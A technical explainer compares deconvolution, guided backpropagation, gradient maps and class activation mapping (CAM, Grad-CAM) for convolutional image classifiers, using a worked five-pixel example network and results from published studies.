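# Comparing deconvolution, activation maps, neuron visualisation and LIME on the same convolutional network

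## What a convolutional network computes and what one can ask about it

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data arranged in a grid, above all images. It is best known for image classification, which means giving a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "wombat" or "space shuttle". The network passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which responds to small local patterns in the output of the layer below, and it ends with one number for every possible label. It learns these patterns during training, when an algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that wrong answers become rarer. A large network has tens of millions of weights, and a reader cannot tell from a list of them why the network labelled a particular photograph "wombat".

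Four families of methods are widely used to study convolutional networks. Deconvolution runs an activation backwards through the network to show which pixels caused it. Activation maps show where on an image a feature fires or, in class-specific versions, where the evidence for a label lies. Neuron visualisation synthesises an input that strongly activates a chosen unit, which shows what kind of pattern the unit responds to. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one image to estimate which regions the output depends on. All four produce pictures, so it is easy to use one method's picture to answer a question that only another method can settle. Avoiding this mistake takes some knowledge of what the network computes.

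### The parts of a network

A filter is a small grid of weights. To apply it, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along by a step and repeats this. This operation is called convolution. The resulting grid, called a feature map, has high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that picks out vertical edges does so anywhere in the image. One layer holds many filters, each with its own feature map, and a filter in the next layer covers a patch of all those maps at once. Each feature map, or channel, counts as a unit of the network, and so does each class output. Many authors call a unit a "neuron".

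After the convolution, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, adopted it to speed up training. In their test, a small network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older tanh function. The ReLU also makes the network harder to interpret. Without it or another nonlinear function, each output of a stack of convolutions would be a single weighted sum of pixels, and the weights would be enough to explain it.

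Max pooling then shrinks the map by dividing it into small neighbourhoods, commonly 2 by 2, and keeping only the largest value in each. This discards the exact position of the largest value and all the smaller values, so a pixel that contributes only to discarded values can change slightly without affecting the output.

The top of the network converts its last feature maps into one score per class, called a logit. Older designs do this with fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every value in the layer below. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map by its mean, partly because fully connected layers are hard to interpret and "act as a black box" between the maps and the classes. In that design, each class has its own feature map, and the mean of that map is the class score. Later networks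 add one linear layer after the pooling, so that each class score is a weighted sum of the means. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the error with global average pooling was 10.41 per cent, compared with 10.88 per cent for the better of two fully connected versions.

The last step is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

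P(class i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_n exp(s_n)

A class's probability can rise while its own score stays the same, if the scores of the other classes fall. For this reason, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, recommend using the score rather than the probability as the target when synthesising an image for a class.

### A network of five pixels

Real networks have too many numbers to follow by eye, so this section uses a tiny network with the same parts. Its input is a row of five pixels with brightness (0, 2, 2, 0, 1), which form a bright bar two pixels wide, a gap, and a dimmer pixel at the right-hand end. Filter A has the weights (−1, 1) and responds to dark-to-light edges, where a pixel is brighter than the one on its left. Filter B has the weights (1, 1) and responds to brightness. Each filter fits in four positions along the row. The network applies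 a ReLU to the filter outputs, max-pools each map over positions 1–2 and over positions 3–4, and takes the mean of each pooled map. The class score is 3 times the mean of A minus 1 times the mean of B. The class could roughly be called "thin bright lines", since edges raise its score and broad bright areas lower it.

At position 1, filter A covers the pixels 0 and 2 and gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 2. The rest goes the same way:

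| Step | Filter A (edge) | Filter B (brightness) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, positions 1 to 4 | 2, 0, −2, 1 | 2, 4, 2, 1 |
| After ReLU | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 4, 2, 1 |
| After max pooling | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weight for the class | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 4.5 | −3 |

The score is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. The −2 in A's row marks where the bar ends and the image turns dark again, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

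B is the most active unit in this network, with the highest single value and a mean twice that of A, but it lowers the class score by 3 points. A picture of where the network is most active would highlight the bright bar, which a reader could mistake for evidence in favour of the class.

Activity and influence can differ in large networks too. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position, the activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct label. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. This is one of three examples they chose to print, so it shows that the difference occurs but not how often.

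### From edges to object parts

The receptive field of a value inside the network is the region of the image that can affect it. In the five-pixel network, each convolution value has a receptive field of two pixels and each pooled value has a receptive field of three. The left-hand pooled value depends on pixels 1 to 3 and the right-hand one on pixels 3 to 5. Stacking layers widens the field. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, point out that two layers of 3 × 3 filters cover 5 × 5 pixels and three layers cover 7 × 7, with fewer weights than a single layer of 7 × 7 filters. Pooling between layers widens the receptive field faster.

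These sizes are upper limits. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence within the field falls off quickly from the centre in a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical field matters in practice. A unit near the top of the network may have a field as large as the photograph and still depend mostly on the middle of it.

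The growth of the receptive field largely explains why early layers respond to edges and late ones to parts of objects. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, so it can learn an edge, a corner or a spot of colour, but nothing as large as a dog's face. The next layer works on maps of edges and colours over a wider area, and can combine them into corners and textures. Training selects combinations that help to separate the classes, because these lower the error.

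Zeiler and Fergus saw this progression when they traced activations back to pixels in a network much like that of Krizhevsky and colleagues. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. They identified these patterns by eye, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured what units respond to in *Network Dissection*. They took images in which people had labelled colours, textures, parts and objects, mostly pixel by pixel, and checked whether the places where a unit was most active overlapped with one of the labels. Colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for parts and objects appeared in the fifth. The method can only find concepts that are labelled in the data. Among the units that people could interpret,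 raters accepted the method's description for 71 per cent in the fifth layer but only 37 per cent in the first, where the range of labels was too limited.

### ImageNet and the reference networks

Most comparisons of explanation methods use networks that came out of one contest, the ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 the annual challenge used a subset with 1000 classes, roughly 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.25 per cent in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer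 Vision* (2026), while a trained human gets about 5 per cent wrong. For the localisation task, annotators also drew a box around every instance of the labelled object in the validation and test images, which makes it possible to check whether a heatmap falls on the object.

Four networks, or families of networks, recur:

- **AlexNet**, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. It won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.
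- **VGG**, by Simonyan and Zisserman, uses small 3 × 3 filters throughout and likewise ends in three fully connected layers. The common version, VGG-16, has 16 layers with weights.
- **GoogLeNet**, the first of the Inception family, runs filters of several sizes side by side. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, gave it 22 layers and a twelfth of AlexNet's weights. It ends in average pooling and one linear layer.
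- **ResNet-50** has 50 layers and shortcut connections that add the input of a block to its output, so that the block only has to learn the difference. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, also ended it in global average pooling and a linear layer.

The five-pixel network ends the same way as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last feature maps in those two networks are grids of 7 × 7 values. A picture made from them is coarse because each value stands for a patch 32 pixels wide.

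### Kinds of question

One can ask what makes a hidden unit, such as filter B, fire, or what supports a given class label. These questions can have opposite answers, as the five-pixel score shows. Asking about a hidden unit also assumes that a single unit means something on its own. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them (mathematically, a rotation). The mixtures preserve all the information and allow exactly the same classifications, but they matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units. This gives some reason to study units one by one, though it doesn't guarantee that any given unit has a clear meaning.

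It also matters whether the question concerns one image or all inputs. Filter A gives zero everywhere on a row of five equally bright pixels, so it does not detect brightness. The image with the bright bar is not enough to show this, because A has its highest value next to the bar. Deconvolution, activation maps and LIME explain the network's behaviour on a particular image, whereas neuron visualisation needs no photograph and aims to show what a unit responds to in general.

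A heatmap over a dog's head shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to the ears, the texture of the fur or its colour. In the five-pixel image, filters A and B both have a value of 2 at position 1, A because of the edge there and B because of the brightness, so marking the two pixels would not show which property produced the value. A synthesised image, by contrast, shows what a pattern looks like, but not whether or where it occurs in a given photograph.

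What is present in the network is not necessarily what its output depends on, and we can only test dependence by changing something. Setting pixel 5, the dim one, to 0 lowers A's second pooled value from 1 to 0, leaves B's pooled values unchanged, and lowers the score from 1.5 to 0. Setting pixel 3, half of the bright bar, to 0 raises the score from 1.5 to 3. The dim pixel therefore supports the class, while the bright one counts against it. The result of such a test also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that even the colour of the covering square affected how important a region appeared to be.

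Grün and colleagues distinguish methods that treat the network as a black box, altering the input and observing the output, from methods that use its internal structure. LIME is a black-box method. The other three families need the network's weights or internal activations, so someone who can only send images to an online service and read its outputs cannot use them.

### Why the network and the data must stay the same

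When two methods produce different pictures, the cause may be the method, the network or the data behind the network. Grün and colleagues applied one method, a later one related to deconvolution, to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, using the same two photographs, which all four networks classified correctly and with high confidence. The pictures still differed, and they looked more sharply focused for the networks with lower error rates. Two photographs judged by eye are weak evidence for that trend, but they are enough to cast doubt on a comparison between deconvolution on AlexNet and a class activation map on a ResNet, since some of the difference in sharpness could come from the networks. Grün and colleagues used a single VGG-16 when they compared methods.

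Training data have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which centres on objects, with AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million images of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The network trained on scenes developed more detectors for high-level concepts. A longer study of the same technique, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also lists the number of training iterations and the initial weights among the factors that affect how interpretable the units are. "The same network" must therefore mean the same trained weights, since the units in two copies of one architecture may detect different things. The five-pixel network has one set of weights and one image, so any disagreement between two methods must come from the methods or from the questions they are used to answer.

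## Deconvolution: tracing an activation back to pixels

In the five-pixel network, filter B's left-hand pooled value is 4, and a reader can work out by hand which pixels produced it. A value in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet depends on thousands of pixels through five rounds of filtering, so tracing it takes an algorithm. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus introduced one that runs the trained network in reverse, from features down to pixels. They call the reversed network a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler and others had earlier proposed deconvnets to learn features from unlabelled images, but here the deconvnet learns nothing and reuses the filters of the network under study.

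### From one activation to a picture

An image first goes through the network in the normal direction. The user then picks one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and applies three operations to each layer on the way down:

1. Unpooling puts each pooled value back where it came from. Max pooling discards positions, so the algorithm has to record the position of every maximum during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. All other positions get zero.
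2. Rectifying replaces negative values with zero. The feature maps of the original network are never negative after the ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.
3. Filtering spreads each value over the patch below it in proportion to the filter's weights. A filter normally turns a patch into one number, and its transposed version turns one number back into a patch.

In the five-pixel network, B's largest pooled value is the 4 on the left. B had the values 2 and 4 at positions 1 and 2, so the switch points to position 2 and unpooling gives (0, 4, 0, 0). Rectifying changes nothing. The weights (1, 1) then spread the 4 over pixels 2 and 3, giving (0, 4, 4, 0, 0), the bright bar. A's largest pooled value is 2, from position 1. Its weights (−1, 1) turn this into (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0), a step from dark to light. The −2 remains because filtering comes after rectifying, and it means that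 A's value would fall if pixel 1 became brighter.

These pictures show which property each filter responds to, which an outline of the pixels does not. Filter A responds to a step and filter B to evenly bright pixels. Because the switches come from one particular image, each picture resembles a piece of that image in which some structures are stronger than others, not a general picture of what the unit prefers.

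### What the pictures contained

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps from layers 2 to 5 and found each map's nine highest activations across the ImageNet validation images. They projected each activation separately and printed the nine results beside the matching image crops. Showing nine examples instead of one gives some idea of how much an input can vary while still exciting the same map.

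These pictures showed the progression from corners in layer 2 to textures, object parts and whole objects. In layer 2, the nine projections for a map looked much alike. In higher layers they varied more. For example, one layer-5 map responded to keyboards and others to dogs, in a range of poses. The projections also exaggerated some details, such as the eyes and noses of dogs in layer 4.

For one map in layer 5, the nine crops seemed to have little in common. The projections showed the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. Someone who saw only the crops would probably have looked for a connection between the objects. This is the best-known example of what deconvolution can add to a set of top images, but it involves only one map, which two people interpreted by eye.

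Zeiler and Fergus also used deconvolution to see how features changed during training. They projected the strongest activation of selected maps back to pixels after 1, 2, 5 and more passes through the training data, up to 64. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

### A change to the first layer

AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 pixel filters that move four pixels at a time, a stride of 4. These filters can be viewed without deconvolution because their weights apply directly to pixels. Zeiler and Fergus saw a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns in them, with little in between. The deconvolved pictures from layer 2 showed another problem, aliasing (false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely), which they blamed on the large stride. In their own version, they reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2, and the layer-2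 pictures were cleaner, with no visible aliasing.

The new network also made fewer mistakes on the ImageNet validation set:

| Network | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Changed network | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Five AlexNets combined, by Krizhevsky and colleagues | 38.1 | 16.4 |
| Five changed networks combined | 36.7 | 15.3 |

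A further combination of six networks, one with larger middle layers, reached a top-5 test error of 14.8 per cent, the best published result at the time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first layer. The changed network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had only partial ones because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split it across two graphics processors. The pictures gave a good reason to try a smaller stride, and the revised design lowered top-5 error by 1.6 points, but it is unknown how much of that drop came from fixing the fault seen in the pictures.

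### Three ways back through a ReLU

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman produced a similar picture in a different way, by computing the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. This gradient measures how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes it in one backward pass. Like deconvolution, backpropagation sends values through pooling layers using the same switches and through convolutions using the same transposed filters. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that the only substantial difference between the two methods is how they treat the ReLU.

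Let x be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The expression [x > 0] equals 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The last two columns give the result for two pairs of numbers:

| Method | Signal passed down | x = 2, R = −0.5 | x = −2, R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R · [x > 0] | −0.5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | max(R, 0) | 0 | 0.75 |
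| Guided backpropagation | max(R, 0) · [x > 0] | 0 | 0 |

The gradient rule blocks the signal at every position where the ReLU was inactive for this image, since a tiny change there has no effect on the output. The deconvnet rule blocks negative signals, which belong to features that would lower the chosen unit's value, whether or not the position was active. Guided backpropagation applies both rules.

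Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* because deconvolution worked poorly in the higher layers of their network. They had replaced max pooling with convolutions of stride 2, which left no switches for the deconvnet to use. Their ImageNet network had a top-1 error of 41.2 per cent, close to AlexNet's 40.7, with a sixth of the weights. In its lowest layers the deconvnet still produced clear patterns, even without an input image, but in higher layers it produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They attribute the failure in higher layers to units that respond to many inputs that look different from one another. No single pattern can represent such a unit, so the picture has to take its details from a particular image.

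Guided backpropagation gets these details from the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Suppose the five-pixel network had no max pooling and instead averaged each map over all four positions. The class weights of 3 and −1 would then send a signal of 0.75 to every position of A and −0.25 to every position of B. The deconvnet rule blocks B's signal and lets A's through everywhere. Contributions from neighbouring positions cancel, and the picture is (−0.75, 0, 0, 0, 0.75), whatever the image was. Guided backpropagation lets A's signal through only at positions 1 and 4, where A was active. Its picture is (−0.75, 0.75, 0, −0.75, 0.75), which marks both dark-to-light edges in the actual image.

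To compare the methods on their large network, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides with max pooling after training, which made switches available. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might disadvantage the deconvnet, so they also tried a version of AlexNet that had max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

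### Evidence that rectification hides

A clean picture can leave out information. If we start from the class score instead of a filter in the original five-pixel network with max pooling, each pooled value of A receives a signal of 1.5 and each pooled value of B receives −0.5. The switches send A's signals to positions 1 and 4 and B's to positions 2 and 3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
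|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Deconvnet | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Pixel 3 lies under both of B's positions, so its gradient is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The deconvnet rule sets both of B's signals to zero, so pixel 3 appears irrelevant, although switching it off doubles the score from 1.5 to 3. If B's class weight were −10 instead of −1, the score would drop to −25.5, but the deconvnet's picture would be the same. Grün and colleagues describe the deconvnet as finding the pixels with a beneficial effect on a unit. That description is fair, because the deconvnet cannot show evidence against a class when that evidence arrives through a filter with a negative weight.

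The gradient has the correct sign, but it describes only small changes. At a slope of −1, darkening pixel 3 from 2 to 0 would raise the score by 2, to 3.5, but the score actually rises only to 3. Once the pixel falls below 1, B's right-hand maximum moves from position 3 to position 4, which pixel 3 doesn't affect, and the slope changes from −1 to −0.5.

Guided backpropagation agrees with the deconvnet here because max pooling selected only positive values, so the condition [x > 0] removes nothing more. In large networks, the same coincidence is part of a serious objection to both methods.

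### Is it a picture of the unit or of the image?

A deconvolution depends on the unit the user picks and on the switches, which come from the image. Guided backpropagation also uses the record of active ReLUs, which comes from the image too. If the result is meant to characterise the unit, it should change when the user picks a different one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet by keeping the records from one image fixed and starting the backward pass from the most active unit in a layer, then from a random unit, and then from a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially in the last layer, whether they used the deconvnet, the gradient or the combined rule. They compare this result to a property of the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Randomising the strength of every wave but keeping its phase, which fixes where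 the crests fall, leaves the edges of the image visible. Switches and ReLU records likewise store where features occurred but not how strong they were, which is enough to redraw the outlines.

They also built eight versions of the reversed network, with and without each component. The edges of objects appeared only when the backward pass included a ReLU. Switches made less difference. With the combined rule, the shape stayed recognisable even when unpooling put every value in the middle of its neighbourhood. This is consistent with guided backpropagation working well on a network without pooling.

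Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain mathematically why this happens. They begin with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, in which every weight is an independent random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Such a network has learned nothing. Under guided backpropagation from a class score, an image patch y receives the sum

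Σ_i max(v_i, 0) · [w_i · y > 0] · w_i

where w_i is filter i and v_i is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class. With many filters, the sum approaches a product of averages. The average of max(v_i, 0) is the same positive number for every class, so the choice of class drops out. The condition w_i · y > 0 keeps only the filters that point within 90 degrees of the patch, if one thinks of both as arrows. Their sideways parts cancel out, and what remains points in the direction of the patch itself. Putting all the patches back in their places approximately restores the image.

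Both conditions are necessary. Without the backward ReLU, the positive and negative v_i average to zero and the picture is noise, as it is for the plain gradient. The deconvnet also produces noise without the forward condition, because the filters themselves then average to zero. Max pooling roughly supplies this missing condition, because it nearly always selects positive responses. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to a random network of this kind, the deconvnet picture of a tabby cat changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

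The filters also have to be small and numerous. For 3 × 3 filters on three colour channels, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1, and larger filters need more. A fully connected layer, in which each unit covers the whole image, gave a poorer picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional layer did with 64 filters. The five-pixel network has only two filters, too few to average over, and its pictures for A and B differ.

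Trained weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the networks people want to explain. Nie and colleagues extend it with a looser argument. Training makes the early layers discard some patches, such as those without edges, so the restoration is only partial. They then argue that units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have such similar distributions of incoming weights that they all send back nearly the same picture. They support this step with histograms of two units' weights. Two units can have the same histogram but place their large weights on different features, so the case for trained networks depends mainly on experiments.

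They ran one of these on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured how much a picture changed between two randomly chosen class scores. It changed far more for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They conclude that the gradient is sensitive to the class and the other two are not. The conclusion about the other two is more convincing, because the gradient maps also differed greatly in a VGG-16 with random weights, which has not learned any classes. Noisy maps can differ greatly without containing information about the label, and this may be why Mahendran and Vedaldi, who judged the pictures by their general appearance, found the gradient insensitive too. In another test, Nie and colleagues made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same even though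 the label had changed.

### What survives the objection

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove the recovery result for guided backpropagation and several related methods under the milder assumption that the filters point in all directions equally often. The weights need not follow a bell curve. They tested this on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Filters drawn evenly from a ring restored the image about as well as bell-curve weights, and filters that favoured some directions did clearly worse, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also helps explain why guided backpropagation changes so little in weight-randomisation checks, which replace trained weights with random ones.

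But training does affect these pictures. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained VGG-16's picture of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the surrounding leaves and branches, whereas the random network's picture kept everything. They propose reading such pictures as the part of the input that gets through the network, rather than as a score of how much each pixel matters. To support this, they fed guided-backpropagation pictures back into a ResNet-18 in place of the photographs. For some images, the network's response stayed about the same, and the network had classified these images correctly more often than the rest.

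Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how well reversed networks separate objects from backgrounds in 4276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They passed each network's output to a standard segmentation program and computed the percentage overlap between the resulting segment and the true outline. On AlexNet the gradient scored 57.1, the combined rule 55.6 and the deconvnet 48.3. A blurry spot in the middle, the same for every photograph, scored 46.3. The gradient and the combined rule thus contain information about where the object is, even if the choice of class hardly affects them. The deconvnet contains almost none beyond what the central spot provides.

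The nine top images for each map are not in doubt either, because they depend only on the unit's activations and not on deconvolution. They would be informative even without the projections. The projections are also more reliable in low layers, where a unit responds to one fairly definite pattern and covers a small patch of the image.

The layer-5 grass map falls between these cases. The nine images, all with grass in them, were selected by how strongly they activated the unit, but the claim that it responds to the grass and not to something else in the crops depends on the projections. Zeiler and Fergus did check, on three other images, that covering the region shown in a projection lowered the map's activity. A more direct control would be to deconvolve a different layer-5 unit on the same nine images. If the grass stood out there too, its prominence would come from the images and the early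 layers. This control can be used for any deep unit and takes little extra work.

### Adjoint inversion

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, starts from the plain gradient rule instead of the deconvnet's. The method keeps one channel's feature map, sets all others to zero, and sends the signal back through the network's transposed derivatives (the adjoint). Between the main stages of the network, and again at the pixels, a small corrector subtracts the average of each map, evens out its contrast, and applies one learned scale and one learned offset. Training adjusts only these scales and offsets, so that a weighted sum of the channels' pictures matches the input image. Because a corrector treats all positions in a map alike, it cannot add shapes, so the spatial detail has to come from the network under study.

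The corrections make a large difference. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the reconstructions scored 0.417 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1. The uncorrected gradient scored 0.048, and a separate network trained to reconstruct images from the same features scored 0.159.

Shu found that the picture from a single deep channel still contains the whole scene, foreground and background, and that channels differ mainly in texture, colour and the brightness of some regions. This agrees with what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw when they changed the starting unit. To get the picture for a class, Shu added up the channel pictures, each multiplied by its weight for that class, on photographs of birds and pets. The channels with positive weights together showed the whole scene, as did those with negative weights, but the sum of the two concentrated on the animal.

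The proposed explanation is cancellation. Write the picture from channel i as C_i · B + δ_i, where B is the scene that all channels share, C_i is the amount of it in this channel, and δ_i is whatever is peculiar to the channel. With class weights w_i, the sum is

B · Σ w_i C_i + Σ w_i δ_i

If the positive and negative terms in Σ w_i C_i nearly balance, the scene they share cancels out and what is peculiar to each remains. This suggests another reason why deconvnet pictures vary so little between classes. A backward ReLU deletes the negative signals, so they cannot cancel the shared scene. This is an inference, because none of Shu's four reconstruction baselines was a deconvnet.

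Each channel contains the whole scene partly because the correctors are trained to reproduce the whole image. When Shu added a mild penalty for spread-out pictures, the energy became more concentrated and the reconstruction remained about as good. An experiment on the classifier provides independent evidence that the regional differences between channels matter. Shu ranked channels by how much of their picture's energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed channels while the network classified other photographs of Birmans. With 70 per cent of the channels removed, the average probability of the correct breed was 0.61 when the tail-heavy channels went first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the tail-heavy channels went last. The test covers only one body part of one breed, but it links the pictures to the network's output by removing the channels themselves, whereas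 Zeiler and Fergus tested their pictures by covering parts of the image.

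## Activation maps: where features fire and where a class finds its evidence

Deconvolution sends an activation back through every layer, and the records it uses along the way can reproduce much of the image regardless of which unit the user picks. Activation maps avoid this problem by stopping at the feature maps and enlarging them to the size of the photograph, but they lose most of the detail. A raw activation map shows a single feature map, while a class activation map adds up all the feature maps in a layer, each weighted by its effect on one class.

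### Raw activation maps

A raw activation map is the grid of values that one filter produces when an image runs through the network, stretched over that image. The stretching usually uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. In the five-pixel network, filter B's map after the ReLU is (2, 4, 2, 1), which peaks over the bright bar. Filter A's map is (2, 0, 0, 1), which marks the two dark-to-light edges.

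Values can be compared within one map, because a filter has the same weights everywhere, but not between maps. If we doubled B's filter weights and halved its class weight to −0.5, B's map would become (4, 8, 4, 2), but every image would get the same score as before.

A raw map also cannot show whether the decision uses the feature. B's class weight is −1, but its map would look the same if the weight were 3 or 0. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a feature map as a map of the presence of a visual pattern. The last convolutional layer of a large network has hundreds of these maps, so explaining a label requires a way to combine them.

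### Class activation mapping

Zhou and colleagues found a simple way to do this for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, as GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and the five-pixel network do. Let f_k(x, y) be the value of feature map k at position (x, y), Z the number of positions, w_k the weight of map k for the class, and b the bias, a constant that the linear layer adds. The class score is

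S = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y)

The order of the additions doesn't matter, so we can combine the maps at each position first and average over positions afterwards:

S = b + (1/Z) Σ_(x,y) M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

M is the class activation map, or CAM. Its mean equals the class score minus the bias, so it breaks the score down exactly by position. Zhou and colleagues sum over positions instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so the sum of their map equals the class score. Draelos and Carin (2020) argue in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that setting the bias to zero is unnecessary, because the bias is the same for every image and never enters the map.

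In the five-pixel network, the maps that go into the average are the pooled ones, with two cells each:

| | Left cell (pixels 1–3) | Right cell (pixels 3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled map of A | 2 | 1 |
| Pooled map of B | 4 | 2 |
| A times its weight, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B times its weight, −1 | −4 | −2 |
| CAM | 2 | 1 |

The mean of (2, 1) is 1.5, the class score. After scaling, B's pooled map (4, 2) would look exactly like the CAM, although B counts against the class. They match because A's pooled values happen to be proportional to B's in this image, but the example shows that two heatmaps can look identical and measure different things.

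A single photograph gives a different CAM for each class. For a picture of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

The derivation holds only if averaging and one linear layer are all that lies between the maps and the scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the modified networks further. VGG's top-5 error on ImageNet rose from 11.4 to 12.2 per cent. The increase is small, but the CAM then explains the modified network, not the original.

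### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. Grad-CAM is short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping. Let y be the class score before softmax and A_k(i, j) the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The method computes how fast y changes with each value in the map and averages these gradients over the map:

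α_k = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, and it needs no retraining. The target can be any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by a guided-backpropagation image to add fine detail, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

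With global average pooling and one linear layer, a small rise in any value of map k changes the score at the rate w_k/Z, wherever the value is. The average of these identical gradients is also w_k/Z, so Grad-CAM equals the CAM divided by Z, with negative values removed. The pooled maps in the five-pixel network have two cells, which gives weights of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B:

1.5 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (4, 2) = (1, 0.5)

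The CAM was (2, 1). Programs rescale a map before displaying it, so CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same picture here. They also produce the same picture at the last layer of ResNet-50, unless the program omits the final ReLU from one of them.

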